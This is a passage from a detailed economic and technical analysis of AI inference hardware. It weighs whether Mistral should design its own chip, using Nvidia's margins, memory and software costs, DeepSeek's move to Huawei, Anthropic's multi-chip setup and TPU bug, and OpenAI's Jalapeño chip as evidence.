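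But all 675 gigabytes have to stay in memory, because the next token may use any of the experts. That is too much for one chip. Four of the chips in the example, sharing the model, would together cost $12 an hour and read 32 terabytes a second from memory. Ignoring the cache again, they would generate up to 780 tokens a second for a single request, at $4.27 per million tokens. With a dense model of the same size, they would generate 47 tokens a second, at about $70 per million.

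In a batch of 64, different requests use different experts, and together they may need nearly all of Large 3. In the worst case, the chips fetch all 675 gigabytes on every pass and produce about 3,030 tokens a second, at $1.10 per million tokens. That is almost seven times the cost of the 100-billion-parameter dense model with the same batch, even though Large 3 needs less than half as much arithmetic per token. Its cost falls to about $0.14 per million only when the batch reaches 512.

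A mixture-of-experts model is therefore cheap to serve only when many people use it at once. Mistral can pool requests from all its customers in its own data centres, but a bank that runs the model on its own premises has fewer users and will usually pay more per token. Tokens from a custom chip would also usually cost more if Mistral installed it at one small site and couldn't keep it busy.

These models also put more strain on the network between chips. In tests summarized on SemiWiki, an industry forum, spreading the experts across the 72 GPUs of an Nvidia rack made fetching the parameters much more efficient, though less so when batches were tiny. Chips that share a model also lose time waiting for each other. *FLINT* (2026) found that the main reason was uneven demand for the experts, which overloads some of the chips. A Mistral chip would need a network built for these models as well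 as a good processor.

### Nvidia's margin

The most obvious saving from a custom chip is Nvidia's profit. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, which means that about $25 of every $100 in revenue went on making and delivering its products. Research and other operating expenses took another $8, leaving $67 as operating profit.

Suppose that in the example, $2 of the $3 an hour pays for Nvidia's hardware and the other dollar covers electricity, the building and everything else. About $1.50 of the $2 would then be Nvidia's gross margin. If Mistral could save all of it, its tokens would cost about half as much.

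Mistral couldn't save the full $1.50. A design partner would charge its own margin, and Nvidia probably gets better terms from foundries and memory makers because it buys so much. If Mistral saved half, its hourly cost would fall to $2.25 and its tokens would be 25% cheaper, before the fixed cost of designing the chip. That is a meaningful saving, but much smaller than Nvidia's margin suggests.

Amazon's results suggest that hourly cost matters more than speed. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports that Trainium3 delivered up to 2.28 times the performance per dollar of a GB300, at $1.05 per chip-hour against $2.31. The lower hourly cost accounts for a factor of 2.2, and the 4% lead in the headline, if it refers to the work each chip did, accounts for nearly all the rest. However, Trainium3 was slower to start answering, at 4.5 seconds against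 1.8 for the slowest tenth of requests.

Avoided margin explains only part of the lower hourly cost. Trainium3's memory is slower than the GB300's, so the chip is presumably cheaper to make. It performs well partly because it uses that memory efficiently. Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) found in *AWS Challenger* that it could reach its full memory speed even when moving small pieces of data, which Nvidia's GPUs can't do. Vera Rubin, the GPU Mistral plans to install in Sweden, still outperformed Trainium3 in their tests.

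Nvidia could also respond by cutting its prices. It expects its gross margin to fall slightly next quarter, to between 71% and 72%, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That leaves plenty of room for discounts, but Nvidia has little reason to offer them while chips are scarce. If supply catches up with demand, a customer with a credible alternative might be able to negotiate a better price, which would weaken the case for building its own chip.

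### Circuitry and power

Engineers originally designed GPUs to draw images, but Nvidia has already removed many of the graphics circuits from its data-centre GPUs, as Chen and colleagues point out. This limits how much money a custom chip can save by leaving those circuits out. Nvidia has also added AI circuits in successive generations since 2017.

There may be more to save on arithmetic. A GPU needs enough arithmetic capacity to train models and process prompts quickly, and much of that capacity sits idle during decode. A chip just for decode could have fewer arithmetic units and use the space or money for memory. But its designer would have to buy high-bandwidth memory from the same few manufacturers as Nvidia, and Ma and Patterson report that its price per gigabyte rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025. An operator would also need other chips to process the prompts.

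Electricity is a small part of the cost of a token. SemiAnalysis' results for the GB300 imply that each GPU uses about 2.1 kilowatts, presumably including its share of the surrounding equipment. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is 21 cents an hour, or 7% of the $3 in the example. Halving the power would reduce the cost of a token by less than 4%.

Power matters much more when a site has a fixed supply. On these figures, the 10 megawatts at Les Ulis are enough for about 4,700 GB300s. A chip that did the same work with half the power would let Mistral sell twice as many tokens from the site. OpenAI says its 700-watt chip delivers up to 1.9 times the throughput per kilowatt of a 1,400-watt Nvidia GPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU*.

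Most of the energy goes into moving data. Patel and Singh put one access to external memory at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip. A chip saves power mainly by moving less data or moving it shorter distances, and Nvidia has been improving at this too. Forkast reports tests in which a GB300 system ran about 20 times as many AI agents per megawatt as the H200, the GPU on which Mistral trained Large 3. That gain is much larger than the one OpenAI reports for its own chip, although the two figures come from different tests.

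### Number formats

If the model in the example used 4 bits per parameter instead of 8, it would shrink to 50 gigabytes. With 64 requests and their caches, each pass would move 114 gigabytes instead of 164, and the cost per million tokens would fall from about $0.27 to $0.19. Halving the size of the caches as well would bring the cost down to half the original.

Nvidia already offers fast 4-bit arithmetic with NVFP4, so a custom chip without it could be at a disadvantage. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026) found in *The Iron(wood) Throne* that Google's chip was the cheapest way to serve one large model at 8 bits, but that Nvidia's GPUs were cheaper still at 4 bits, with some loss of accuracy. On another model, Google's chip at 8 bits matched Nvidia's GB300 at 4 bits.

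Software can also compress the parameters for storage and expand them on the chip before the calculation, which saves memory traffic even on hardware without 4-bit arithmetic. Patel and Singh describe methods that store parameters in three or four bits with little loss of accuracy. A custom chip could go further with a format suited to Mistral's models, but Mistral would first have to show that the models still gave good answers in it.

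### Memory and networks

The more ambitious way to save money is to change how the memory works. Cerebras and Groq, two American chip companies, tried to avoid high-bandwidth memory by filling their chips with SRAM, a very fast memory that sits next to the arithmetic units but holds little data for its size. Ma and Patterson write that language models soon became too large for SRAM and both companies later had to add external memory.

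Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, also conclude that designs based on DRAM, the type of memory used in high-bandwidth stacks, have fundamentally better throughput per dollar and per watt. They work for Nvidia, which sells such designs, but Google's engineers reach a similar conclusion about SRAM. Davies and colleagues add that when several chips share a model, each exchange between them must take only about a microsecond. If it takes much longer, the chips spend their time waiting and fast memory helps little.

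Ma and Patterson suggest several improvements, including a network designed for short delays, processors placed closer to memory, and stacks of flash memory, the kind used in solid-state drives. One flash stack could hold 512 gigabytes, while the high-bandwidth stack they compare it with holds 48. Flash is slow to respond and wears out when rewritten often, so it wouldn't suit the cache, but it could hold a model's parameters, which don't change while the model is in service. A single stack could hold most of Large 3 at 8 bits per parameter, which would reduce the number of chips needed to serve it.

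A small company could adopt an idea like this before Nvidia, which has to build GPUs for many kinds of customer. This is probably the best technical argument for a custom chip, because the saving wouldn't depend on Nvidia's prices. It is also the riskiest approach, because few of these technologies have a long record in data centres, and Nvidia could buy the same memory once another company had proved it worked.

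### Software

Software determines how much of a chip's potential an operator can use. Quilici and colleagues compared AMD's MI355X with Nvidia's GPUs running GLM 5.3, using the open-source program SGLang on both. At 150 tokens a second per user, Nvidia's cost efficiency was up to five times better. They concluded that tokens from the AMD chip would cost more than Nvidia's even if the chip were free, because the operator would still pay for electricity and hosting.

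With AMD's own serving software, though, the same chip was cheaper than the GB300 over part of the range, so the large deficit came from the software. If Mistral designed a good chip but served its models with poor software, it could lose everything it saved by not paying Nvidia's margin.

Better software also makes the GPUs Mistral already owns cheaper to run. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that software alone made Nvidia's systems up to 1.6 times faster than in the previous round of an industry benchmark. In the example, a gain of that size would reduce the cost per million tokens from $0.27 to $0.17, a larger saving than Mistral would get by keeping half of Nvidia's gross margin. However, some gains make users wait longer, as with a scheduling change described by Quilici and colleagues that raised output by 141% but increased the median wait for the first token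 from 36.5 to 59 seconds.

Together, these effects make a chip's arithmetic speed a poor guide to its value. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to serve AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

### Designing for future models

A new chip typically takes two or three years to reach a data centre and then has to work for several more, so its designers have to guess what the models of that period will need. Mistral's Mixtral 8×7B, released in December 2023, had 46.7 billion parameters, and Large 3, released two years later, had 675 billion. A chip designed around Mixtral would have been ready at about the time Mistral's main model grew to 14 times that size.

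Changes in model design can also alter how much memory and arithmetic a chip needs. Patel and Singh describe several changes to attention that shrank the KV cache, including one used in Mistral's early models. Quilici and colleagues mention a newer method, in Qwen3.5, that replaces the growing cache in many layers with a store of constant size. If that became standard, a chip with a lot of expensive memory for long conversations might have more than it needed. Diffusion models, which produce a whole block of text at once and then refine it, would be a bigger problem. According to Ma and Patterson, they need more arithmetic but not more memory speed, so a chip that gave up arithmetic for memory would be badly suited to them.

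How much this matters depends on how specialised the chip is. Engineers can reprogram chips like Google's and Amazon's when models change, much as they can a GPU, but they can't alter the amount of memory, the network connections or the number formats the arithmetic units support. A chip with one model's calculations built into its circuits could be much more efficient but might be useless for the next model. Patel and Singh conclude that custom chips are best for large, stable workloads, and that GPUs remain the flexible default.

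Because Mistral also designs its models, it could choose the size and structure of a future model to suit its chip, which a company that sells chips to everyone can't do. But its researchers would then have to keep to those choices for years, even if a competitor found a better design. And many of its customers run its models on GPUs, so a model that worked well only on Mistral's chip would be hard to sell to them.

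Nvidia's GPUs will also have improved by the time a custom chip is ready. HardverFokusz.hu reports that Vera Rubin was 95% faster than the GB300. Assuming a Vera Rubin GPU costs 30% more per hour, its tokens would be a third cheaper than the GB300's. A custom chip meant to halve the GB300's costs would then save only 25% compared with Vera Rubin. Nvidia would probably also have released another generation before Mistral could install the chip.

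## Running models on chips that other companies design

Mistral can try to produce tokens more cheaply without designing a chip. It can adapt a model to a chip that another company already makes, then buy or rent more if the tests go well. The work with outside chip designers that Mensch described in May is an early stage of this. Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek have gone much further. Anthropic runs its Claude models on chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia, and DeepSeek now serves one of its models on chips from Huawei.

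### Moving a model to another chip

Engineers begin by choosing a workload, ideally one with heavy, steady traffic and a model that will stay in service long enough to justify the effort. For Mistral, that probably means the services it hosts itself, where customers never deal with the chips.

Developers usually write the program that describes a model's calculations in a general framework such as PyTorch, and a compiler translates it into instructions for a particular chip. The model's parameters need no translation. Google has a compiler called XLA for its custom AI chips, which are called tensor processing units (TPUs). Huawei's CANN software platform does for its Ascend chips what CUDA does for Nvidia's.

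The first compiled version may work but run slowly. A serving program gets much of its speed from kernels, short programs that engineers tune for one operation on one kind of chip. Kernels written in CUDA won't run on a TPU or an Ascend, so engineers have to rewrite them. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) lists six sets of code for which DeepSeek released Ascend support on 30 September. They include DeepGEMM, which multiplies matrices, FlashMLA, which handles attention, and DeepEP, which passes data between chips that hold different experts. Another is TileLang, a language for writing kernels that can compile for more than one make of chip. A company that leaves CUDA for a language like this will have less work to do the next time it changes chips, though it will still have to tune for each chip's memory and network.

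The new version then has to answer as well as the old one, which is hard to check. Chips round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice leaves 256, while adding the two 1s together first gives 258. Two chips that add in different orders will calculate slightly different probabilities for the next token, and one different token can change the rest of the answer. Mason (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab as saying that a model on a single system can answer the same question differently even when the software always picks the most probable token.

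Comparing two answers word for word is therefore of little use. Engineers can instead compare the probabilities that the two versions assign to the same tokens, then test both versions on coding, mathematics and other skills. These tests need many questions to detect small differences. If a model gets 80% of 1,000 questions right, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so a test of that size could easily miss a one-point drop.

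The company should next measure the cost of running its models at the speed customers need and on traffic like theirs. The AMD chip discussed earlier looked hopeless with one serving program and competitive with another, so a poor first result may be due more to the software than the chip. A chip designer's own best result can make the chip look better than it would be in practice. The company should send the new chips live traffic only after these tests, starting with a small share and keeping enough GPUs free to take it back.

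### Mistral's tests

Mistral has served customers on Cerebras's SRAM-based chips before. In February 2025 it used them for Flash Answers, a new mode of its assistant Le Chat that produced up to about 1,000 words a second. Mistral has since combined Le Chat with its coding tools in a product called Vibe. In May, Mensch did not name any of the chip designers he was working with, so it is unclear whether Cerebras still handles any of the assistant's traffic.

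In *Can Europe Build an AI Champion?*, Mensch said that Mistral's software stack "can fit on any hardware", and gave the example of Singtel, the Singaporean telecoms company, which is installing Mistral's cloud platform on its own machines. He did not say whose chips those machines contain. If they are Nvidia's, the example shows that Mistral can move its platform to another company's data centre, which is much easier than moving it to chips that Nvidia didn't design.

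Koyeb, the start-up that Mistral bought in February, could help with the last steps. It ran customers' programs on servers that the customers didn't have to manage. Software of that kind could let Mistral shift requests between chips as prices and loads changed. Mensch credited the acquisition with helping Mistral serve models more efficiently, but he was talking about GPUs.

Running its models on other companies' chips requires little work from Mistral because the chip designers do much of the porting. A designer can start porting Mistral's open models without a contract. A young chip company needs well-known models to show to buyers, which gives Mistral some influence over what the designer works on. Mistral still has to check the results itself, since the designer has an incentive to present the model and settings that suit its chip best.

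Mensch's remarks suggest that Mistral is somewhere between porting its models to new chips and measuring how well they run. He expected the work to matter for "the total cost of ownership", but he gave no cost per token and did not describe any live traffic on a new chip.

### DeepSeek's move to Huawei

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but that the company could not complete a successful training run even with Huawei's engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's GPUs for training and kept working on Ascend for inference.

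That inference work has now reached customers. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek released the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend 950 chips, and said the system was already handling substantial traffic. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), requests over a two-hour period averaged about 98,000 input tokens. The median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each answer arrived at about 138 tokens a second.

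These are good speeds, but the wait is short in large part because of caching. According to DeepSeek's figures in 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), a Chinese news report, 97.2% of the input was already in the cache, so the chips had to process only about 2,760 new tokens per request. At full load each chip processed about 26,000 new tokens a second, so a 98,000-token prompt with nothing cached would take nearly four seconds of one chip's time. A customer whose prompts seldom repeat would get much less from the same hardware.

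DeepSeek also estimated that each chip brings in about 118 yuan an hour in revenue at off-peak prices, or roughly $17 at seven yuan to the dollar. Without the chip's hourly cost, this figure doesn't show whether Ascend is cheaper than a GPU.

Shan and Patel point out that DeepSeek can't buy all the computing power it needs and Huawei has no leading AI laboratory to prove what its chips can do, so both gain from working together, and saving money was not DeepSeek's main reason for this move. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. For Mistral, the case is good evidence that a skilled team can make a non-Nvidia chip work for demanding, long-running sessions, but weaker evidence that the effort is worthwhile for a company free to buy Nvidia's GPUs. DeepSeek can still use Nvidia's chips, because the code it released also runs on Blackwell GPUs.

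### Anthropic's mix of chips

Although Anthropic can buy from Nvidia, it spreads its work over several kinds of chip. The prospectus for its stock-market listing describes software that assigns each job to Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, or GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. The software lowers costs and makes Anthropic less dependent on any one supplier. The company says it took "years of significant investment to build" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

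Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by June 2033, according to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). It expects to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031. Forlini also reports payments of up to $120.5 billion through 2029 for the use of Nvidia GPUs owned by SpaceX. An amendment of 10 November put Anthropic's total purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing, at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

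According to the investment site inter.capital, the April 2026 agreements cover up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium capacity and about 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs from 2027. The TPU capacity alone is about 65 times that of Mistral's two French sites. A team of specialists for each kind of chip is a small expense at that scale but would be a noticeable one for Mistral.

Anthropic uses several suppliers but still depends on them. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, and they all sell AI services that compete with Claude. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" when capacity is short, and could learn about its business from what it orders. It has begun leasing computing capacity in data centres set up for its own use, partly to depend less on these rivals. Mistral would face the same problem if it rented TPUs or Trainium from a cloud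 company, and it would also disappoint customers who came to it for a European service.

### How a port went wrong

In August and early September 2025, Claude gave some users noticeably worse answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the problem to three overlapping faults. The first, a routing error unrelated to the make of chip, sent some requests to servers set up for very long prompts. InfoQ (2025) reports that it affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second was a wrong setting on TPU servers, which made Claude occasionally produce stray characters, such as Thai or Chinese in reply to a question in English.

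The remaining fault was in the code that XLA compiled for TPUs. To produce a token, a model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks at random among the likeliest. Finding the likeliest tokens is a top-k operation, which selects the k largest numbers in a list. Accelerators do this slowly because their designers optimised them for multiplying matrices. *A Faster Generalized Two-Stage Approximate Top-K* describes a common shortcut, which is to cut the list into equal chunks, keep the largest number from each, and sort only those. If the two likeliest tokens are in the same chunk, the method drops the second. With 1,000 chunks and tokens in random order, the chance is about one in 1,000. The method should always keep the likeliest token, because its probability is the largest in its chunk.

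On TPUs, Claude sometimes dropped that token. Anthropic had noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround. It traced the problem to a mismatch between number formats, which Kellogg (2025) also explains in *Anthropic full postmortem*. The model calculated probabilities in bfloat16, but the compiler ran some steps in 32 bits to save time. Suppose two tokens score 20.10 and 20.15. In 32 bits the second scores higher, but bfloat16 stores both as 20.125. If one step finds a maximum of 20.15 and the next checks the 16-bit scores against it, no token qualifies and the best candidate is dropped.

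On 25 August 2025 Anthropic corrected the mismatch with new code and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a second error. For some batch sizes and model configurations, the compiler's version of the approximate top-k operation returned completely wrong results.

Finding the error took weeks. Anthropic first noticed it in Haiku 3.5 and withdrew the new code from that model on 4 September. It then realised that complaints from Opus 3 users fitted the same pattern, and withdrew the code there on 12 September. It never managed to reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 but withdrew the code there as well, to be safe. The error came and went depending on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether engineers had switched on debugging tools. The other two faults confused matters further because, as the company wrote, "each bug produced different symptoms on different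 platforms at different rates".

Anthropic's usual tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token. Anthropic worked with Google's XLA team to repair the compiler and switched to an exact top-k operation, which by then was no longer much slower. The company also added a test for unexpected characters, which runs whenever new code is installed.

Compilers for GPUs have bugs too, so this doesn't show that TPUs are unreliable. But every additional kind of chip has its own compiler, kernels and rounding, and a company has to test each model on each kind of chip. Four models on three kinds of chip make twelve combinations, and the tests have to run again after every significant change to the software. Anthropic had years of experience with TPUs and direct access to the people who write the compiler, while a small team at Mistral would have neither when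 working with a start-up's new chip.

### Whether the saving covers the work

The fixed cost is still low compared with the cost of designing a chip. Suppose that moving Mistral's main models to a new chip takes 20 engineers one year and costs $5 million, and that the chip does the work of a GPU for a quarter less than the $3 an hour assumed earlier. Each chip would then save 75 cents an hour, or about $6,570 a year, and Mistral would need about 760 of them to recover the cost within a year. That is roughly a sixth of the number of GB300s that Les Ulis could power. If models change so often that the engineers can never move on to other work, Mistral would have to keep about 760 chips running every year to break even.

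Dividing traffic between two kinds of chip also makes batches smaller, because requests on one kind can't join a batch on the other, and Large 3 is cheap to run only in large batches. Mistral would do better to move a whole model or a whole site than to split a busy service between chips.

Mistral would also still pay a supplier's profit margin, but to AMD, Google or a start-up instead of Nvidia. Switching would be worthwhile only if that margin were smaller or the chip better. Financing can add to the cost. Broadcom, Google's partner on TPUs, has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion towards its chip rent. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the interest builds up instead of falling due in cash. At 9% compounded yearly, a $1 billion loan would grow to about $1.54 billion in five years.

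Some chips aren't sold to companies that want to run their own data centres. TPUs seem to be for sale, at least to large customers. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a debt deal of about $36 billion in which a separate company buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for sites in several American states. Anthropic buys its Trainium capacity through Amazon's cloud business, an arrangement that wouldn't fit Mistral's promise to control its service from end to end.

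Even a modest number of other chips could give Mistral bargaining power and a second source of supply. Nvidia will take the threat of a lost order more seriously if Mistral already serves paying customers on a rival's hardware. A second source also helps if GPUs arrive late or the American government restricts them, although another American company's chips might fall under the same restriction. Mistral should avoid buying this flexibility with long minimum commitments. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic owes its three cloud suppliers $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, while its own customers can leave at any time.

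### Anthropic's plan for its own chip

Even with all these suppliers, Anthropic has decided to design a chip. In April 2026, NDTV reported that Anthropic was exploring the idea, had no dedicated team and might still drop it. In July, Liu reported in *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* that the work was at an early stage and that Anthropic was in discussions with Samsung, which has since co-led Mistral's funding round. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly explores custom chip manufacturing with Samsung*, Anthropic had not yet decided what the chip would do or how powerful it should be. But it had hired Clive Chan, an early member of the chip teams at Tesla and OpenAI.

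Anthropic confirmed the plan on 5 August. A spokesperson said the company would design the processor together with its future models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026). Anthropic was recruiting chip designers and verification engineers, who check designs for errors before manufacture, and planned to train Claude to do some of that checking. By the time of its stock-market listing, it was testing how much of an advantage Claude could give it in chip design, according to The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude’s Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors*. The company has described the chips it gets from Amazon, Google and Nvidia as central to its strategy, so its own chips would probably supplement them for some years.

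SiliconANGLE expects the chip to be for inference. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. A chip used only to serve customers would have applied to less than $3 billion of that spending, which could still be well over Mistral's revenue target for the whole year.

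## Designing a first chip with a partner

OpenAI has done roughly what Mensch described. On 24 June 2026, OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, which is for inference only. OpenAI is far larger than Mistral, but it too was a model developer that had never designed a chip, so its project is the best guide to the work and time involved.

### From workload to tape-out

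A chip project begins with a description of the workload, including the models the chip will run, the length of prompts and answers, and the speed users expect. OpenAI (2026) drew on the systems behind ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, and on its plans for future models. Mistral would have less information about its workload, because most of its customers run its models on their own machines.

Next, the architects decide how much arithmetic, memory and networking the chip needs. Jalapeño has 216 gigabytes of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, and can fetch 15.4 terabytes a second from it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). It can perform up to 3,400 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or about 220 for each byte it fetches. Amazon's Trainium3 can perform 514 per byte, so a smaller share of Jalapeño's 8-bit arithmetic capacity would sit idle during decode.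 Each of Jalapeño's 64 groups of cores has its own slice of memory, which shortens the distance data travels.

OpenAI decided against separate chips for prefill and decode because the balance between the two changes during the day (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026, *OpenAI Jalapeño*). With separate chips, one group can sit idle while requests queue for the other, and the KV cache has to cross the network between them. OpenAI chose a single design that handles both stages, although it is less than ideal for either.

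Engineers then write the circuit design as register-transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies what the circuits do on each tick of the chip's clock. Verification engineers simulate the code to find errors, since fixing one after manufacture can take months. In physical design, other engineers turn the code into a layout of transistors and wires and check that signals arrive on time. The company freezes the RTL so that these engineers can finish the layout, which then goes to the foundry in a step called tape-out.

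OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom "brought specific knowledge", according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). OpenAI calls Broadcom's part "silicon implementation", which normally means doing most of the physical design and preparing the chip for manufacture. A design partner also brings circuits it has already used in other chips, which the industry usually calls intellectual property. TBPN Digest (2025), a news summary, reported that Broadcom would provide intellectual property. The companies have not listed these circuits, but they probably include the links that carry data on and off the chip, because those are hard to design and Broadcom specialises in them. Marvell, MediaTek and the Taiwanese company Alchip do similar work for other customers.

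### From the first samples to a working rack

OpenAI taped out Jalapeño in November 2025, and TSMC makes it on a 3-nanometre process. Accounts differ on when the first samples reached the laboratory. Shan and colleagues wrote in late August that OpenAI had worked on actual chips for only three months, but the timeline in ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report of OpenAI's conference talk, shows Codex running in early 2026. By June, samples were running an OpenAI model at the intended speed and power.

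Engineers usually find something to correct or improve in the first samples, so the company tapes out a revised version, called a stepping. Jalapeño's first stepping is A0. According to Shan and colleagues, a second, B0, was already being manufactured in August and should do about 25% more work per watt.

Celestica, a Canadian electronics manufacturer, worked on the circuit boards and racks. Each rack holds 128 Jalapeño chips, and ordinary AMD processors in a second rack beside it control them. Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 switches, which it also sells to other customers, connect the chips in a rack and can join 16 racks into a 2,048-chip system. A network that large could help with future models that are too big for one rack. Shan and colleagues put this kind of networking at only about 10% of the whole system's cost.

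Software work has to start before the chips arrive. OpenAI built a simulator that predicts the chip's performance to within 5%, so its engineers could try out programs without the hardware. They write kernels in Gluon, OpenAI's own language, and some are about 3,000 lines long. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) acknowledges that each new family of models still needs new kernels.

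The last step is to install the racks in data centres and learn how often they fail. OpenAI planned to collect reliability data with its data-centre partners until January 2027.

### The nine months

OpenAI and Broadcom say that Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which they believe is a record for an advanced chip. According to ServeTheHome's coverage of a talk, the nine months run from the first RTL, which puts the start at about February 2025, but the architectural concept dates to late 2024. Shan and colleagues count from the hiring of the first team members in mid-2024 and get about 16 months, which they still call extremely fast.

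Most of the waiting also comes after tape-out. OpenAI says at one point in its announcement that the chip took nine months "from design to production", but Shan and colleagues expect production to increase gradually during 2027, with most of the year's output coming at the end. The project will have taken about three and a half years from the first hiring to large-scale production, and the nine months are a little over a fifth of that.

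OpenAI says its models helped engineers explore designs and shortened the cycle of changing the circuits, measuring the result and checking it. ServeTheHome reports that engineers could make major changes until the day they froze the RTL. AI also made the matrix multiplication unit 10% smaller than the human design OpenAI compared it with, which left room for more arithmetic. The conditions of that comparison are not fully clear.

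None of this shows how many months AI saved. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the extent of the saving "was very surprising to us", according to All About Circuits, but calculating it would require an estimate of how long the same team would have taken without AI. The team also had an experienced leader in Richard Ho, who runs OpenAI's hardware programme and previously worked on Google's TPUs, and it could rely on Broadcom's engineers and existing circuits. Mistral could probably get similar AI tools, but it would also have to find experienced leadership and a partner like Broadcom.

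AI may have helped more with the software. OpenAI's team used Codex to get three open models running well on Jalapeño within two months, although none was in the original plan. For selected parts of one model, kernels written by AI ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than those written by OpenAI's experts. If other developers can repeat this, a lack of software will hold back new chips less than it did in the past.

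### The measurements at Hot Chips

OpenAI presented its first measurements on 25 August at Hot Chips, an annual chip design conference. It used InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. The DeepSeek and Kimi models were in MXFP4, a 4-bit number format. The table shows each system's highest throughput per kilowatt of the chip's rated power and its shortest time to complete an answer.

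| Model | Nvidia GPU compared | Tokens per second per kilowatt, Jalapeño and GPU | Shortest time for an answer, Jalapeño and GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 and 44,960 | 1.03 s and 1.80 s |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 and 11,781 | 1.65 s and 5.99 s |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 and 11,862 | 1.56 s and 5.31 s |

Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt. The throughput results come from large batches and the response times from small ones. The throughput figures appear to count prompt tokens as well as answer tokens, and prompts make up about eight in nine tokens in this test.

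OpenAI also published much larger ratios, which are easy to misread. On DeepSeek R1, it reported 104 times the GB300's throughput per kilowatt at 169 tokens a second per user. That is the GB300's top speed, at which it can serve very few users at once.

The tests in the table did not use speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass. OpenAI ran a separate comparison on DeepSeek R1 in which only the GB300 used it. According to ServeTheHome, this narrowed Jalapeño's lead in work per watt from about 1.7 times to about 1.5 times.

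SemiAnalysis staff watched the benchmark runs in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied the numbers. The results didn't cover long agent sessions, so a good result on 8,000-token prompts isn't enough to predict how Jalapeño will perform with customers.

### Work per watt and cost per token

Comparing performance per watt favours Jalapeño because it is rated at 700 watts and the GB300 at 1,400. Per chip, the GB300 outperforms Jalapeño by about 20% on DeepSeek R1 and 30% on Kimi K2.5, according to OpenAI's figures.

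The rated power also leaves out the rest of the system. Shan and colleagues estimate that Jalapeño's two racks draw about 160 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip. Compared with the 2.1 kilowatts calculated earlier for a GB300, that would reduce Jalapeño's lead on DeepSeek R1 from 1.7 times to about 1.4 times. The lead could be somewhat larger in practice, because OpenAI measured no more than 550 watts of sustained power per chip in these tests.

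OpenAI has good reason to care about watts because, according to Shan and colleagues, it is currently limited by electrical power in data centres, not by money or floor space. Mistral could face the same limit at Les Ulis once the site is full.

Jalapeño's lead in work per watt doesn't by itself make its tokens cheaper. Each chip produced about 17% fewer DeepSeek tokens than a GB300, so its tokens cost less only if its hourly cost is more than about 17% lower. EconoTimes put the GB300 at $2.31 an hour, so Jalapeño would have to cost less than about $1.93.

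Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said in September that Jalapeño can run advanced models at half the cost of a GPU (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). If Tan meant the GB300, the DeepSeek figures imply a cost of about 96 cents an hour. That is plausible because Trainium3 costs $1.05 an hour, but Tan sells the chip and Millward's report gives no calculation.

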